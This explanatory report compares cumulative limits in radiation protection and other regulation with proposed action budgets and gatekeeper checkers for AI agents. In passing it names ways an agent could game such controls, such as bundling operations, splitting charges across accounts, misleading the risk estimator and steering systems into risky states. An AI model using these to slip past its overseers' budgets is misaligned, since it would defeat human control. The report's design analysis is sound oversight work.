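# Cumulative exposure limits in safety regulation and what they offer for AI action budgets

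## Why checking each action is not enough

A cumulative limit caps the total of some quantity over many events, rather than the amount in each event. Safety regulators use such limits in radiation protection, aircraft maintenance, road haulage and pollution control, where one exposure does little harm but a long series of them does a lot. Researchers have recently proposed cumulative limits for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like send messages, make payments or change files, with little human input between steps. An action budget is a cumulative limit on what an agent, or a group of agents, may do before it must stop or ask.

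Suppose that each action of an agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and that the actions are independent, so that one going wrong has no bearing on whether another does. Write p for that chance. A single action then passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one serious harm is what remains:

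1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This comes to about 9.5% for 1,000 actions and about 63% for 10,000. A reviewer checking any one of those actions would have found very little wrong with it.

A cruder figure, the number of actions n multiplied by the chance of harm per action p, is often good enough. The product np is always at least as large as the true probability of one or more harms.

| Actions | Chance of at least one harm, if independent | Upper bound np |
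|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | above 100%, so no information |

Mathematicians call np the union bound. It is convenient because it holds whether or not the events are independent. If the same batch of n actions were run a million times, the average number of harms per batch would be np however the harms clustered, because averages add even when the events are related. Each batch with any harm adds at least one to the total count, so the share of such batches cannot exceed the average number of harms per batch, which is np.

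Clustering can only lower that share. If one hidden flaw makes all 1,000 actions fail together or not at all, the chance of any harm falls to 1 in 10,000, but a bad batch then causes 1,000 harms instead of one. Correlated failures like this are a separate problem for anyone who adds up harms. The bound is exact if no two harms ever occur in the same batch.

The union bound does require p to describe each action as the agent takes it, in the situation its earlier actions have produced. In an experiment modelled on traffic monitoring, *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* found that agents could steer a system into risky states that made further risky actions more likely. A p measured from a fresh start would be too low in those states.

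*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a related point about testing whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task. A clean test record is evidence about single attempts from prepared starting points, but the risk in use comes from repeated attempts and depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has three stages, each with a 10% chance of success per try. An agent that must return to the beginning after every failure needs about 1,110 tries on average to finish, while one that keeps the stages it has passed needs 30.

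### The gatekeeper proposal

Developers mostly establish safety by testing the AI system before release. Another approach is to check the system's outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which must prove that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand how the AI system works internally.

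Here, a "gatekeeper" is a separate checker that approves or blocks each action an AI system proposes before the action takes effect. The term comes from *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds speculative research. *Safeguarded AI* uses the term more broadly, for a whole workflow that includes proofs about an agent's general behaviour.

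Such a checker needs a number to compare with a threshold, but the true probability of harm is unknown. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) developed a safe substitute. The checker maintains many rival theories of how the world works, weighted by how well they fit the observations so far, and drops those whose weight falls below a cut-off. It then calculates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm under each remaining theory, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with a suitable cut-off, this highest probability is at least as high as the true one at every step of a run, with overall confidence 1 − δ. The proof requires that the true theory was among the candidates from the start and had some weight.

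In that result, the chance δ that the method itself goes wrong covers the entire run, however long, but the threshold C applies to each action separately. By the union bound, the chance of at least one harm in n approved actions is therefore at most δ + nC. If δ is 1% and C is 1 in 10,000, this bound is 11% after 1,000 actions. After 10,000 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The experiment in the same paper shows that knowing each action's risk more accurately does not remove the effect. An agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps, and if the reward at any step goes above a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends. One checker has the true probability of an explosion for every option, which no real checker would have. It kept explosions near zero when its threshold was low, but explosions were frequent when it allowed every action with a risk below 10%. Bengio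 and colleagues note that if every action had a risk of exactly 10%, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

Errors in the world model compound in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Even a flawless proof that a policy is safe over n steps then justifies confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, that is 37%.

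Lowering the threshold for each action can limit the total risk, but only if the operator knows the number of actions beforehand. To hold the total at 1% over 10,000 actions, the operator would set C at 1 in a million and still check each action separately, which amounts to dividing a budget equally in advance. This is difficult for an agent that runs until someone switches it off. A lower threshold can also block more harmless actions. When Bengio and colleagues set their checker to consider even unlikely theories, it rejected almost every action, including harmless ones, and a stricter threshold could only have made it reject more.

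An equal threshold for every action is also stricter than necessary. It forbids an action with a 1 in 100,000 risk even if the agent will only ever take five such actions. The union bound also holds for unequal risks, where the total risk is at most the sum of the separate bounds. So an operator who wants to stay under 1% can add up the bounds for each action and stop the agent when the sum reaches 1%. That would allow 500 actions at 1 in 100,000 together with 5,000 at 1 in a million.

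A more serious reply is that a gatekeeper need not be limited to checking single actions. The specifications in Dalrymple's programme describe whole trajectories, for instance by setting an upper bound on the probability that someone is harmed within a given period. A proof that the system meets such a specification would bound the total risk for that period. Such proofs are hard to obtain for long periods in an open environment, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying the system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. This makes each proof easier, but someone still has to add up the risk across a larger number of periods.

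ARIA has meanwhile chosen to broaden its mathematical toolkit rather than build specialised AI systems to use it. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the rapid advance of general AI systems. By May 2026 Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's founding document, reported that £18 million once meant for fine-tuning AI systems had gone to the toolkit, and judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. These changes affect who will adopt gatekeepers and when, but they do not solve the compounding problem, and the controls that operators use in the meantime are cruder. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes conventional controls as allowing or denying an action by rule, or searching for anomalies afterwards, without considering how much of the operator's risk budget remains.

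### Accumulation and combination

A second weakness of per-action checks is that some actions are harmless alone but harmful together. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that is allowed to read a customer's transaction history and to send email. If it reads the history and then emails it to a stranger, it has leaked the data through two permitted steps.

A running total would be a poor defence here, since two steps use up little of any budget. A checker that takes account of the agent's earlier actions helps more. *SafetyDrift* (2026) builds one that tracks, among other things, the most sensitive data an agent has touched so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials. However, that record is a running maximum, so an agent that has opened a thousand internal files is rated the same as an agent that has opened one. An operator may well need both a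 running maximum and a running total.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) worries about sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions. He grants that developers can weed out individually harmful actions and that short combinations are probably safe too, but nobody has comparable evidence about such long sequences. He proposes limiting how many actions agents may carry out autonomously in sequence, and raising that limit only as experience with slightly shorter sequences accumulates. Several agents can also exceed a limit together when none of them is near it alone. In a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), separate checks approved every purchase by a group of buying agents, but the group still exceeded its owner's risk limit.

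### Three forms of cumulative limit

Capping the total can mean three different things. A lifetime limit is never replenished. For example, an airline must retire certain jet-engine parts after a set number of flights, whatever their condition. A limit within a time window becomes available again, like the hours a lorry driver may drive before a compulsory rest. A rate per unit of activity limits harm in proportion to use, as when aviation regulators require a dangerous system failure to be sufficiently rare per hour of flight.

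For the agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk per action, a lifetime cap of 1,000 actions keeps the chance of ever causing serious harm to at most 10%. A cap of 1,000 actions a day keeps the chance to at most 10% each day, but after ten days the agent can have taken 10,000 actions, and the chance is back at 63%. A rate limit of one expected harm per 10,000 actions never stops the agent, and it limits total harm only if the number of actions is also capped. Without that cap, the operator could double the expected harm by doubling the number of agents and still stay within the limit.

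Refilling a budget makes sense when something recovers in the interval, as a tired driver does by sleeping. It is much harder to justify for irreversible harm, because what the agent destroyed does not recover overnight. A daily action budget may still be worth having because it gives people time to notice a problem before the next day's allowance arrives, but it does not limit the total across days.

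### What it takes to run one

Anyone who sets a cumulative limit has to make much the same decisions, whether the limit applies to a welder in a nuclear plant or a program that issues refunds.

1. Choose what to count. The harm itself is usually invisible until too late, so regulators count a surrogate quantity, something measurable that stands in for it, such as flights for metal fatigue. The amount that one action or exposure takes out of the budget is its charge.
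2. Set the cap, which means deciding how much harm is tolerable and working back to a number.
3. Divide the permitted total among the people, machines or agents that will draw on it.
4. Choose the window, the period over which charges add up. A long window permits short bursts, so many regimes add a ceiling, a level that nobody may exceed even for a moment.
5. Keep the ledger, the running record of charges. It has to follow the person or agent from one employer or system to the next.
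6. Decide what happens when the budget runs out: retirement, a rest that resets the count, a purchase of someone else's unused allowance, or an exception with a named person answerable for it.
7. Check additivity, the assumption that the harm of a series equals the sum of the harms of its members. The union bound offers no help with this, because it limits only the chance that something goes wrong at least once. Ten small spills in one lake may do more damage than ten times the damage of one, and a ledger that simply adds them will then show a balance that is no longer there.

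## Choosing what to count

A welder exposed to radiation in a nuclear plant may develop cancer decades later, or never, and a doctor who finds a tumour usually cannot tell whether radiation caused it. Regulators therefore limit radiation dose, which is measurable at the time of exposure. The unit of dose, the sievert, is probably the most carefully constructed surrogate for harm in safety regulation, so it is a useful model for anyone designing a unit for AI agents.

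### How the sievert works

In the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, *General Provisions* (1991) defines the dose units, and *Occupational Dose Limits* (1991) uses them to set limits for workers.

The starting point is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. One joule per kilogram is one gray (Gy). Absorbed dose measures only energy, so a gray of one kind of radiation can do far more damage than a gray of another.

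The next step is to multiply the absorbed dose by a quality factor for the type of radiation. The factor is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and beta particles, 20 for alpha particles, and between 2 and 11 for neutrons, depending on their energy. The result is the dose equivalent, in sieverts (Sv). One milligray of alpha radiation therefore counts as 20 millisieverts (mSv), and one milligray of gamma radiation as 1 mSv.

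Organs also differ in how readily radiation causes cancer or hereditary damage in them. Each organ has a weight, which is its share of the total risk when the whole body receives a uniform dose. The lungs have a weight of 0.12, the breast 0.15 and the thyroid 0.03, and all the weights add up to 1. Multiplying each organ's dose equivalent H by its weight w and adding the products gives the effective dose equivalent:

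effective dose equivalent = Σ w × H

This is the uniform whole-body dose that would carry the same overall risk. The sum makes sense only if risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, as the regulations assume.

Employers cannot directly measure the dose to a worker's internal organs, so for external radiation a badge reading replaces most of this calculation. The reading estimates the dose equivalent 1 cm below the skin, and employers must use it in place of the effective dose equivalent unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved another method. The figure must be for the most exposed part of the body, so an employer cannot lower the recorded dose by putting the badge somewhere sheltered.

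Radioactive dust that a worker breathes in may irradiate the lungs for years, and a badge cannot register it. US regulators count all of that future exposure in the year of the intake, even if the worker retires a week later. They use the committed dose, which is the total dose an organ will receive in the 50 years after the intake.

Suppose a worker's badge shows 10 mSv for the year, and she has also inhaled an alpha emitter that will deliver 2 mGy to her lungs over the next 50 years.

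1. The committed dose to her lungs is 2 × 20 = 40 mSv.
2. Its contribution to her effective dose is 40 × 0.12 = 4.8 mSv.
3. Her total for the year is 10 + 4.8 = 14.8 mSv, against an annual limit of 50 mSv.

The dust does not count against next year's limit, although it will still be irradiating her then. If the 2 mGy had come from gamma radiation, it would have added only 0.24 mSv.

Employers can often skip this calculation. For many radioactive materials, the regulations give an annual limit on intake, the amount that would use up a year's allowance by itself. A worker who has used 20% of her external limit and inhaled 10% of an annual limit on intake has used 30% of her allowance. Adding fractions lets employers count very different exposures against one allowance.

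The sievert also doesn't account for age, sex or individual sensitivity, so the same number of sieverts carries different risks for different people. The weights have also changed since ICRP, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national rules, first introduced a single quantity of this kind, the effective dose equivalent, in 1977. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) updated both sets of weights, but in August 2026 US law still used the 1977 quantity. The same exposure can therefore give different numbers of sieverts in different countries.

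### Carbon dioxide equivalent and the choice of horizon

Governments add up greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, meaning the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over a chosen period. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades. So a tonne of methane counts as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and roughly 30 over 100 years.

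The choice of time horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose a plant could cut its methane emissions by 10 tonnes, but only by emitting 500 tonnes more carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the methane cut is equivalent to 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the change is an improvement. Over 100 years, it is equivalent to only 300 tonnes, so the change makes things worse. The right horizon depends on how much one cares about warming in the near future, which physics cannot determine.

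When an AI agent signs a two-year contract or sets up a program that runs every night, much of the effect also comes long after the act. By analogy with committed dose, the operator would count the whole commitment against the agent's budget on the day the agent makes it. Otherwise the agent could start each budget period with nothing counted against it, even as its obligations accumulated.

### What makes a good unit

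These examples suggest four criteria.

1. Someone can measure the quantity at the time of the act, and preferably before it, because a gatekeeper needs to know the charge in order to block the action. Badges come close to this. Inhaled material is harder, and for substances that clear slowly from the lungs, US employers may delay the record by up to seven months while they take more measurements.
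2. The quantity rises with harm. Quality factors exist because energy alone is a poor guide to damage.
3. Charges from different sources can go into one sum.
4. The quantity is hard to game. For instance, an employer who knows which radioactive materials are in the air, but not how much of each, must treat the whole mixture like its most tightly limited component. Not knowing brings no advantage.

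None of the candidates for AI agents meets all four.

| Candidate | Known before the act? | Rises with harm? | Adds across agents? | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of autonomous actions | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Bundle many operations into one |
| Tokens or computing time | Roughly | Hardly | Poorly across different models | Switch to a more efficient model |
| Running time | Roughly | Weakly | Only if parallel time counts in full | Work faster |
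| Money | Usually | For financial loss only | Yes | Commit now and pay later |
| Data touched | Mostly | Depends on sensitivity | Only without double counting | Pass on summaries instead of records |
| Estimated probability of harm | As an estimate | If the estimates are good | Yes, as an upper bound | Mislead the estimator |
| Residual loss | As an estimate | Yes | Within one kind of harm | Pass off a final payment as refundable |

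### Osogami's case for counting actions

Counting actions is most attractive when nobody can describe the harm in advance. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Most research on safe agents judges an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it, but nobody can fully observe that state or list the features that would warn of a catastrophe. Actions are observable, and developers decide beforehand which ones an agent can take.

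Osogami considers counting computation instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. He would keep such thresholds as one part of regulation, but much of an agent's ability now comes from computation during use. That computation is harder to count because several people can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse the stored results of another, and an agent that keeps learning can compress a long search into a single step.

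Osogami's own rule raises the limit one action at a time. Evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk justifies allowing T. Developers would give the regulator a list of the actions available to the agent, a proposed limit, an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence from shorter sequences. He suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, but not tokens or internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the count would cover all their linked actions, although he has no solution for agents that combine by chance.

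The main objection is that equal counts can hide very unequal harms. Mohammadi compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. A limit that counts each of these as one action is either too loose for the contract or too strict for the draft. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models appeared to be irreversible, as classified by Claude itself. A thousand typical calls would therefore include about eight irreversible ones. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so if an agent did nothing but email customers, all thousand of its calls would be irreversible.

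Osogami accepts that the length of a sequence does not directly measure its risk, but argues that longer sequences let an agent reach more outcomes, including dangerous ones. The mathematical rationale in his appendix needs a stronger assumption, that two sequences a small distance apart can differ only slightly in how dangerous they are. He suggests the difference in length as one possible distance. Any two sequences of 1,000 actions are then at distance zero, so the assumption makes them equally dangerous whatever they contain. A distance that compared their contents would avoid this problem. Osogami mentions such measures but considers length easier to apply widely.

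Counts are also easy to game. If an agent writes a program that sends 10,000 emails and then runs it, it has taken two actions if running the program counts as one, or 10,001 if each email counts separately. Developers would propose the definition of an action, and they would have an interest in a coarse one that lets their agents do more within the same limit. An action count may still be worth keeping as a backstop, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of harm that could be too low.

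### Computing, time, money and data

Computation is easy to measure but has little to do with harm. *BAGEN* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, the computation its reasoning uses, from its external budget, the costs it incurs in its environment. A safety budget should be external, because an agent can reason for an hour and change nothing, or delete a database with a few tokens. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, likewise charges for payments, emails and database changes but not for reasoning.

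Limiting running time makes sense for lorry drivers because they get tired, but software doesn't. Anthropic calls running time an imperfect proxy even for autonomy, because better models finish the same work sooner and an agent can run helpers in parallel. A one-hour limit would therefore permit more actions every time the model got faster. Agents would also rarely have reached it at the start of 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work without human involvement was about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

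Money is the easiest quantity to count because payment systems already record it and amounts can be added together. But the amount an agent spends can be a poor measure of the harm it could cause. A £5,000 order that the supplier will refund in full puts little at risk, while an agent could do great harm by spending £50 to publish someone's medical records.

A count of the data touched would cover that case, but it would require some awkward decisions about how to count. Reading a thousand people's records exposes more people than reading one person's record a thousand times. Reading is also less serious than disclosing, and one password can matter more than a million public addresses. *SafetyDrift* ranks data by sensitivity on a five-level scale, but a budget would also have to specify how many internal files count as much as one password.

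### Estimates of risk and loss

If each action is charged its estimated probability of harm, an operator can use the union bound to add the charges across any mix of actions. This works only if the numbers are probabilities, or upper bounds on them, and many risk scores are just rankings. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) grades agents' tool calls from 3 for no risk down to 0 for likely severe harm, and gives a 1 both to likely mild harm and to possible severe harm. Anthropic's risk scale runs from 1 to 10, with 1 for actions that have no consequences if something goes wrong. If an operator added up Anthropic's scores, a thousand harmless actions would use as much of the budget as a hundred of the most dangerous ones.

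Rankings can be good enough for choosing between options. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives low-, medium- and high-risk tools penalties of 0, 1 and 4 when selecting a route to an agent's goal, and notes that the exact value of 4 is unimportant as long as the order and a wide gap remain. In a budget, the exact value would matter a great deal. A budget of 100 allows 25 high-risk actions at a charge of 4 each, but only two at 40, even though the risk order is the same. A charge of 0 allows unlimited low-risk actions.

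In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a score meant to be added up across an agent's steps. Fixed rules rate each step by features such as the tool's name, signs of personal data or secrets, and whether the target is external. A language model then rates the step in context, and the system combines the two ratings into a score that it subtracts from one budget for the whole task. Before a step goes ahead, the system samples several possible outcomes, takes an average of the worst scores, weighted towards the most extreme, and checks that the result fits within the remaining budget. In one set of tests on Llama3-70B, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 88% to 44%. The score is not a probability, so a budget of this kind does not cap the chance of harm.

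Residual loss, the loss that remains after an action has been undone or compensated as far as possible, is the closest of these candidates to harm itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026) offers a rough start by sorting actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation at some cost, and those with no remedy. Even an exact inverse may leave some loss, since a database restored after an hour was still missing for that hour. Mohammadi goes further and charges each action a deliberately high estimate of its residual loss.

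Both kinds of estimate give an agent a reason to split one large action into small ones that look cheaper. Chen shows how to remove that advantage. Let E be the agent's total exposure so far and Φ(E) the total charge for that much exposure. An action that raises exposure from E₀ to E₁ then costs Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀). If the agent goes on to E₂ in a second step, the middle terms cancel:

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] = Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₀)

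The total charge is the same however many pieces the agent uses. But this protection applies only within a single account. Suppose Φ(E) = E², so that each unit of exposure adds more to the charge than the one before. Ten units in one account produce a charge of 100, but five units in each of two accounts produce 25 + 25 = 50. Chen's remedies include combining all accounts under common control and preventing operators from resetting the total by relabelling the same actions.

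### When one number is not enough

The sievert's weights describe the risk of cancer and hereditary damage. Radiation can also injure tissue directly, for example by causing cataracts. These injuries get worse with dose and probably have a threshold. Absorbed dose is the most suitable quantity for setting limits on them, according to ICRPaedia, ICRP's online reference. The occupational rules in the eCFR exclude the lens of the eye and the skin from the combined total and set separate limits for them. They also cap the intake of soluble uranium at 10 milligrams a week, because uranium is chemically poisonous as well as radioactive.

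A combined total can also hide a heavy dose to one organ. The thyroid's weight is 0.03, so a dose of 1,000 mSv to a worker's thyroid adds only 30 mSv to the total, which is within the annual limit of 50 mSv. US law therefore sets a second limit of 500 mSv for any single organ, and this worker would have received twice that.

AI agents need separate budgets wherever restraint in one area should not offset harm in another. Under a single budget, an agent that spent no money could use its whole allowance on disclosing personal data, and the supplier's savings would not help the customers who lost their privacy. Mohammadi's design allows separate charges for money, data loss, availability and legal exposure where no common unit exists, although his simulation did not test them. An action would go ahead only if every budget had room for it. The operator would still need to watch the total, since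 five budgets that each permit a 1% chance of serious harm together permit up to a 5% chance. The American solution of an overall limit plus a limit for each organ would suit agents too.

### What an agreed unit would require

If two companies wanted to compare or combine their agents' budgets, they would need a shared table of charges for different types of action, like the published quality factors for radiation. The table would have to specify which harm the charges represent and how far into the future losses count. Neither the agent nor its operator should set the charges, and unfamiliar actions would need a high default. Mohammadi's system, for example, gives any action it cannot identify the highest charge among the classes that might fit.

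Someone would also have to correct the table against actual losses, which may be the hardest part. Anthropic could observe individual tool calls but had limited visibility into the systems around them, and it could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated. The charges would change as evidence accumulated, as ICRP's weights have, so every ledger entry would need to record the action and the edition of the table used to calculate its charge. An auditor could then recalculate old entries with the new table instead of adding charges from different editions.

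## Setting the cap: radiation workers' dose limits

Measuring exposures in sieverts lets regulators add them together, but it does not determine the cap. The regulations assume there is no safe threshold, an assumption critics dispute, so regulators have to judge how much risk a worker may reasonably bear. American rules state the limit in rem, an older unit. One sievert is 100 rem, so the US annual limit of 5 rem equals the 50 mSv given in the previous section.

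### From a tolerable risk to an annual limit

The calculation needs two inputs, the yearly risk of death that regulators will tolerate and the risk of fatal cancer per sievert:

annual limit = tolerable yearly risk ÷ risk per sievert

Scientists estimate the second input, the risk per unit of dose, mostly from people who received high doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, or 5% per sievert, and calls this estimate widely accepted and probably cautious.

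The first input is a value judgement, which regulators based on the risks of other jobs. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it set the limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. It took most of the new system from ICRP's 1977 recommendations, which treated an occupation as safe if its average risk of death was no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer at the time to be about 1% per sievert, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year corresponded to a dose of 0.01 sieverts, or 10 mSv, a year.

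Yet ICRP recommended 50 mSv. It argued that workers averaged no more than a tenth of this dose where employers observed the limit. An average of 5 mSv carried a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, well within the range of safe industries. A worker who received the full 50 mSv faced a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the benchmark. So the comparison with safe industries held only for the average worker, and only as long as most workers stayed far below the limit.

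The benchmark also counts all deaths equally, which makes it somewhat strict. A fall from scaffolding kills a worker at once, perhaps at 30, while a radiation-induced cancer usually appears decades later and takes fewer years of life. But the rise in the estimated risk mattered more. By 1990, further study of the bomb survivors had raised it to between 4% and 5% per sievert. At 5%, a worker at the 50 mSv limit faces a risk of 1 in 400 for each year of exposure, and even one who receives a tenth of the limit faces 1 in 4,000, well above the old benchmark.

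ICRP responded by cutting its recommended limit to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. At 5% per sievert, 20 mSv carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The NRC kept its limit at 50 mSv a year, citing its regulatory experience. In 2012 its staff proposed preparing the case for a lower worker limit, and the commissioners refused. Three petitions in 2015 sought looser rules, including a limit of 10 rem (100 mSv) a year, and the NRC denied them in 2021. The American limit has therefore stayed the same, although the risk estimate behind it has changed several-fold.

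### What a full career at the limit would mean

An annual limit implies a lifetime risk, even if the rule doesn't specify one. For example, someone who works from age 18 to 68 could receive the full US limit every year.

1. One year at the limit is 0.05 sieverts.
2. Fifty such years add up to 2.5 sieverts.
3. At 5% per sievert, the added risk of fatal cancer is 2.5 × 5% = 12.5%, or one in eight.

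About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to a survey of the evidence that the NRC cites, so this would be a large addition. At ICRP's average limit of 20 mSv a year, the same 50-year career comes to 1 sievert and an added risk of 5%.

The multiplication is rough, since it counts a dose at 67 as heavily as a dose at 20, though the older worker has less time left to develop a cancer. The 5% also applies to a whole population, including children, who are more sensitive to radiation. ICRP's figure for adults of working age is nearer 4%, which would lower the 12.5% to about 10%. The NRC does the same calculation for the public, whose limit is 1 mSv a year, and finds that 70 years at that limit add 0.35 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer.

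The 12.5% figure is the risk that the cap by itself would permit, not the risk of working in an American nuclear plant, where doses are generally low.

### Lifetime allowances, annual limits and averages

Before 1991 the US had a lifetime limit that grew with age. A worker's accumulated dose could not exceed 5(N − 18) rem, where N was the worker's age in years. The allowance was zero at 18, 50 rem at 28 and 100 rem at 38. An employer with a record of the worker's earlier doses could allow up to 3 rem a quarter, or 12 rem a year, as long as the total stayed within the formula. Without such a record the limit was 1.25 rem a quarter.

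Someone who entered the industry at 38 with no previous exposure therefore started with 100 rem of unused allowance. If that worker received 12 rem a year while the allowance grew by 5, the 100 rem would have lasted about 14 years. The 1991 rules replaced the formula with a flat limit of 5 rem a year, and workers can no longer carry unused allowance into the next year.

The change made no difference to the lifetime total for a person who starts at 18 and receives the maximum throughout, since 5 rem a year for 50 years is also 250 rem. It mattered for people who started later or had received low doses in earlier years. The new limit was also stricter than the matching figure of 5 rem suggests, because it covers internal and external dose together, while the older approach controlled them separately.

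To limit cancer risk, NASA caps only the career total. Since 2022, an astronaut of any age or sex may receive no more than 600 mSv from spaceflight over a career. NASA chose this figure to keep the average added risk of fatal cancer below about 3%, even for more sensitive astronauts. At a risk of 5% per sievert, 0.6 sieverts also gives 3%. Separate short-term limits protect organs from direct injury.

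| Limit | Most in one year | First ten years of a newcomer aged 38 | Career from 18 to 68 | Added risk of fatal cancer, at 5% per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US before 1991, 5(N − 18) rem | 120 mSv | 1,200 mSv | 2,500 mSv | 12.5% |
| US since 1991 | 50 mSv | 500 mSv | 2,500 mSv | 12.5% |
| ICRP | 50 mSv | 200 mSv | 1,000 mSv | 5% |
| NASA | No annual cancer limit | 600 mSv | 600 mSv | 3% |

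These limits suit different patterns of work. A pipe fitter in the US could take 45 mSv during every annual refuelling for an entire career. Under ICRP's limit, two such years would use 90 of the 100 mSv allowed over five years, and the employer would have to find the fitter other work for most of the next three. NASA's limit allows an astronaut to take a large dose on one long mission, but the astronaut may then never fly again. It is the only limit in the table that would permanently stop a worker before the age of 68.

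The US has no lifetime dose limit for nuclear workers. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the health physicist Nicole Martinez, an ICRP member, said that the NRC considers lifetime dose impractical to track. She does not see how the agency can loosen the annual limit for planned work, as it now proposes, without considering lifetime exposure.

### Why a cap is not enough

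If risk rises steadily with dose, it does not jump at 50 mSv, and a worker who goes from 10 to 20 mSv takes on as much added risk as one who goes from 40 to 50. The law, however, charges employers nothing for doses below the 50 mSv cap and forbids any dose above it. Because shielding costs money, employers have a financial reason to let doses rise toward the cap.

A cap on each person's dose also lets employers comply without saving any lives. Suppose a repair exposes ten workers to 4 rem each. The employer could instead rotate forty workers through the job, so that each receives 1 rem. This spreads the risk more fairly and keeps each worker further from the limit, but the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses, is still 40 person-rem. On the linear assumption, the expected number of deaths also stays the same, at 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02.

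In addition to staying under the cap, employers must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the wording to "reasonably achievable". US regulators introduced the principle in 1971. It applies at every dose below the cap, so an employer whose workers all receive 10 mSv must still consider whether a reasonable measure would reduce their doses to 8 mSv.

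It is difficult to decide what "reasonably" requires, and one way to do so is to put a price on dose. The NRC multiplies the amount that society is willing to pay to prevent a death by the risk of death per rem to get $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, this values preventing one death at about $10 million. Shielding that costs $30,000 and spares twenty workers half a rem each saves 10 person-rem, worth $52,000, so it is reasonable. If it saved only 4 person-rem, worth $20,800, it would not be. If the only rule were a dose cap, an employer whose workers were under the cap could ignore the shielding in both cases.

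In practice, American companies have set their own prices, which differ widely and are mostly well above $5,200. The NRC's stated test was looser than a formula. Employers had to have reasonable measures in place to track doses and, where necessary, reduce them, but they did not have to achieve the lowest dose possible.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that it would remove ALARA from its rules and keep the dose limits. President Trump had signed an executive order in May 2025 directing the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model behind it, and to consider fixed limits instead.

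The NRC objects that ALARA has no stopping point. It says employers and inspectors came to expect every available reduction, however little it achieved, and that enforcement depended on what a particular inspector thought reasonable. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to telling motorists on a road with a 55-mile-per-hour limit to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees that employers should have a number.

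The agency accepted only part of the executive order's argument. It found no alternative to the linear model that was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected relying on a simple pass-or-fail limit, because such a limit needs a dose below which no cancers occur. A 2020 review the agency cites concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem cap.

The NRC instead proposes a "graded approach", in which set doses trigger set precautions. Employers must already train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those who may receive more than 5 mSv. Planned guidance would add the $5,200 test as one acceptable way to decide on further protection, and an employer could decline a measure that cost more.

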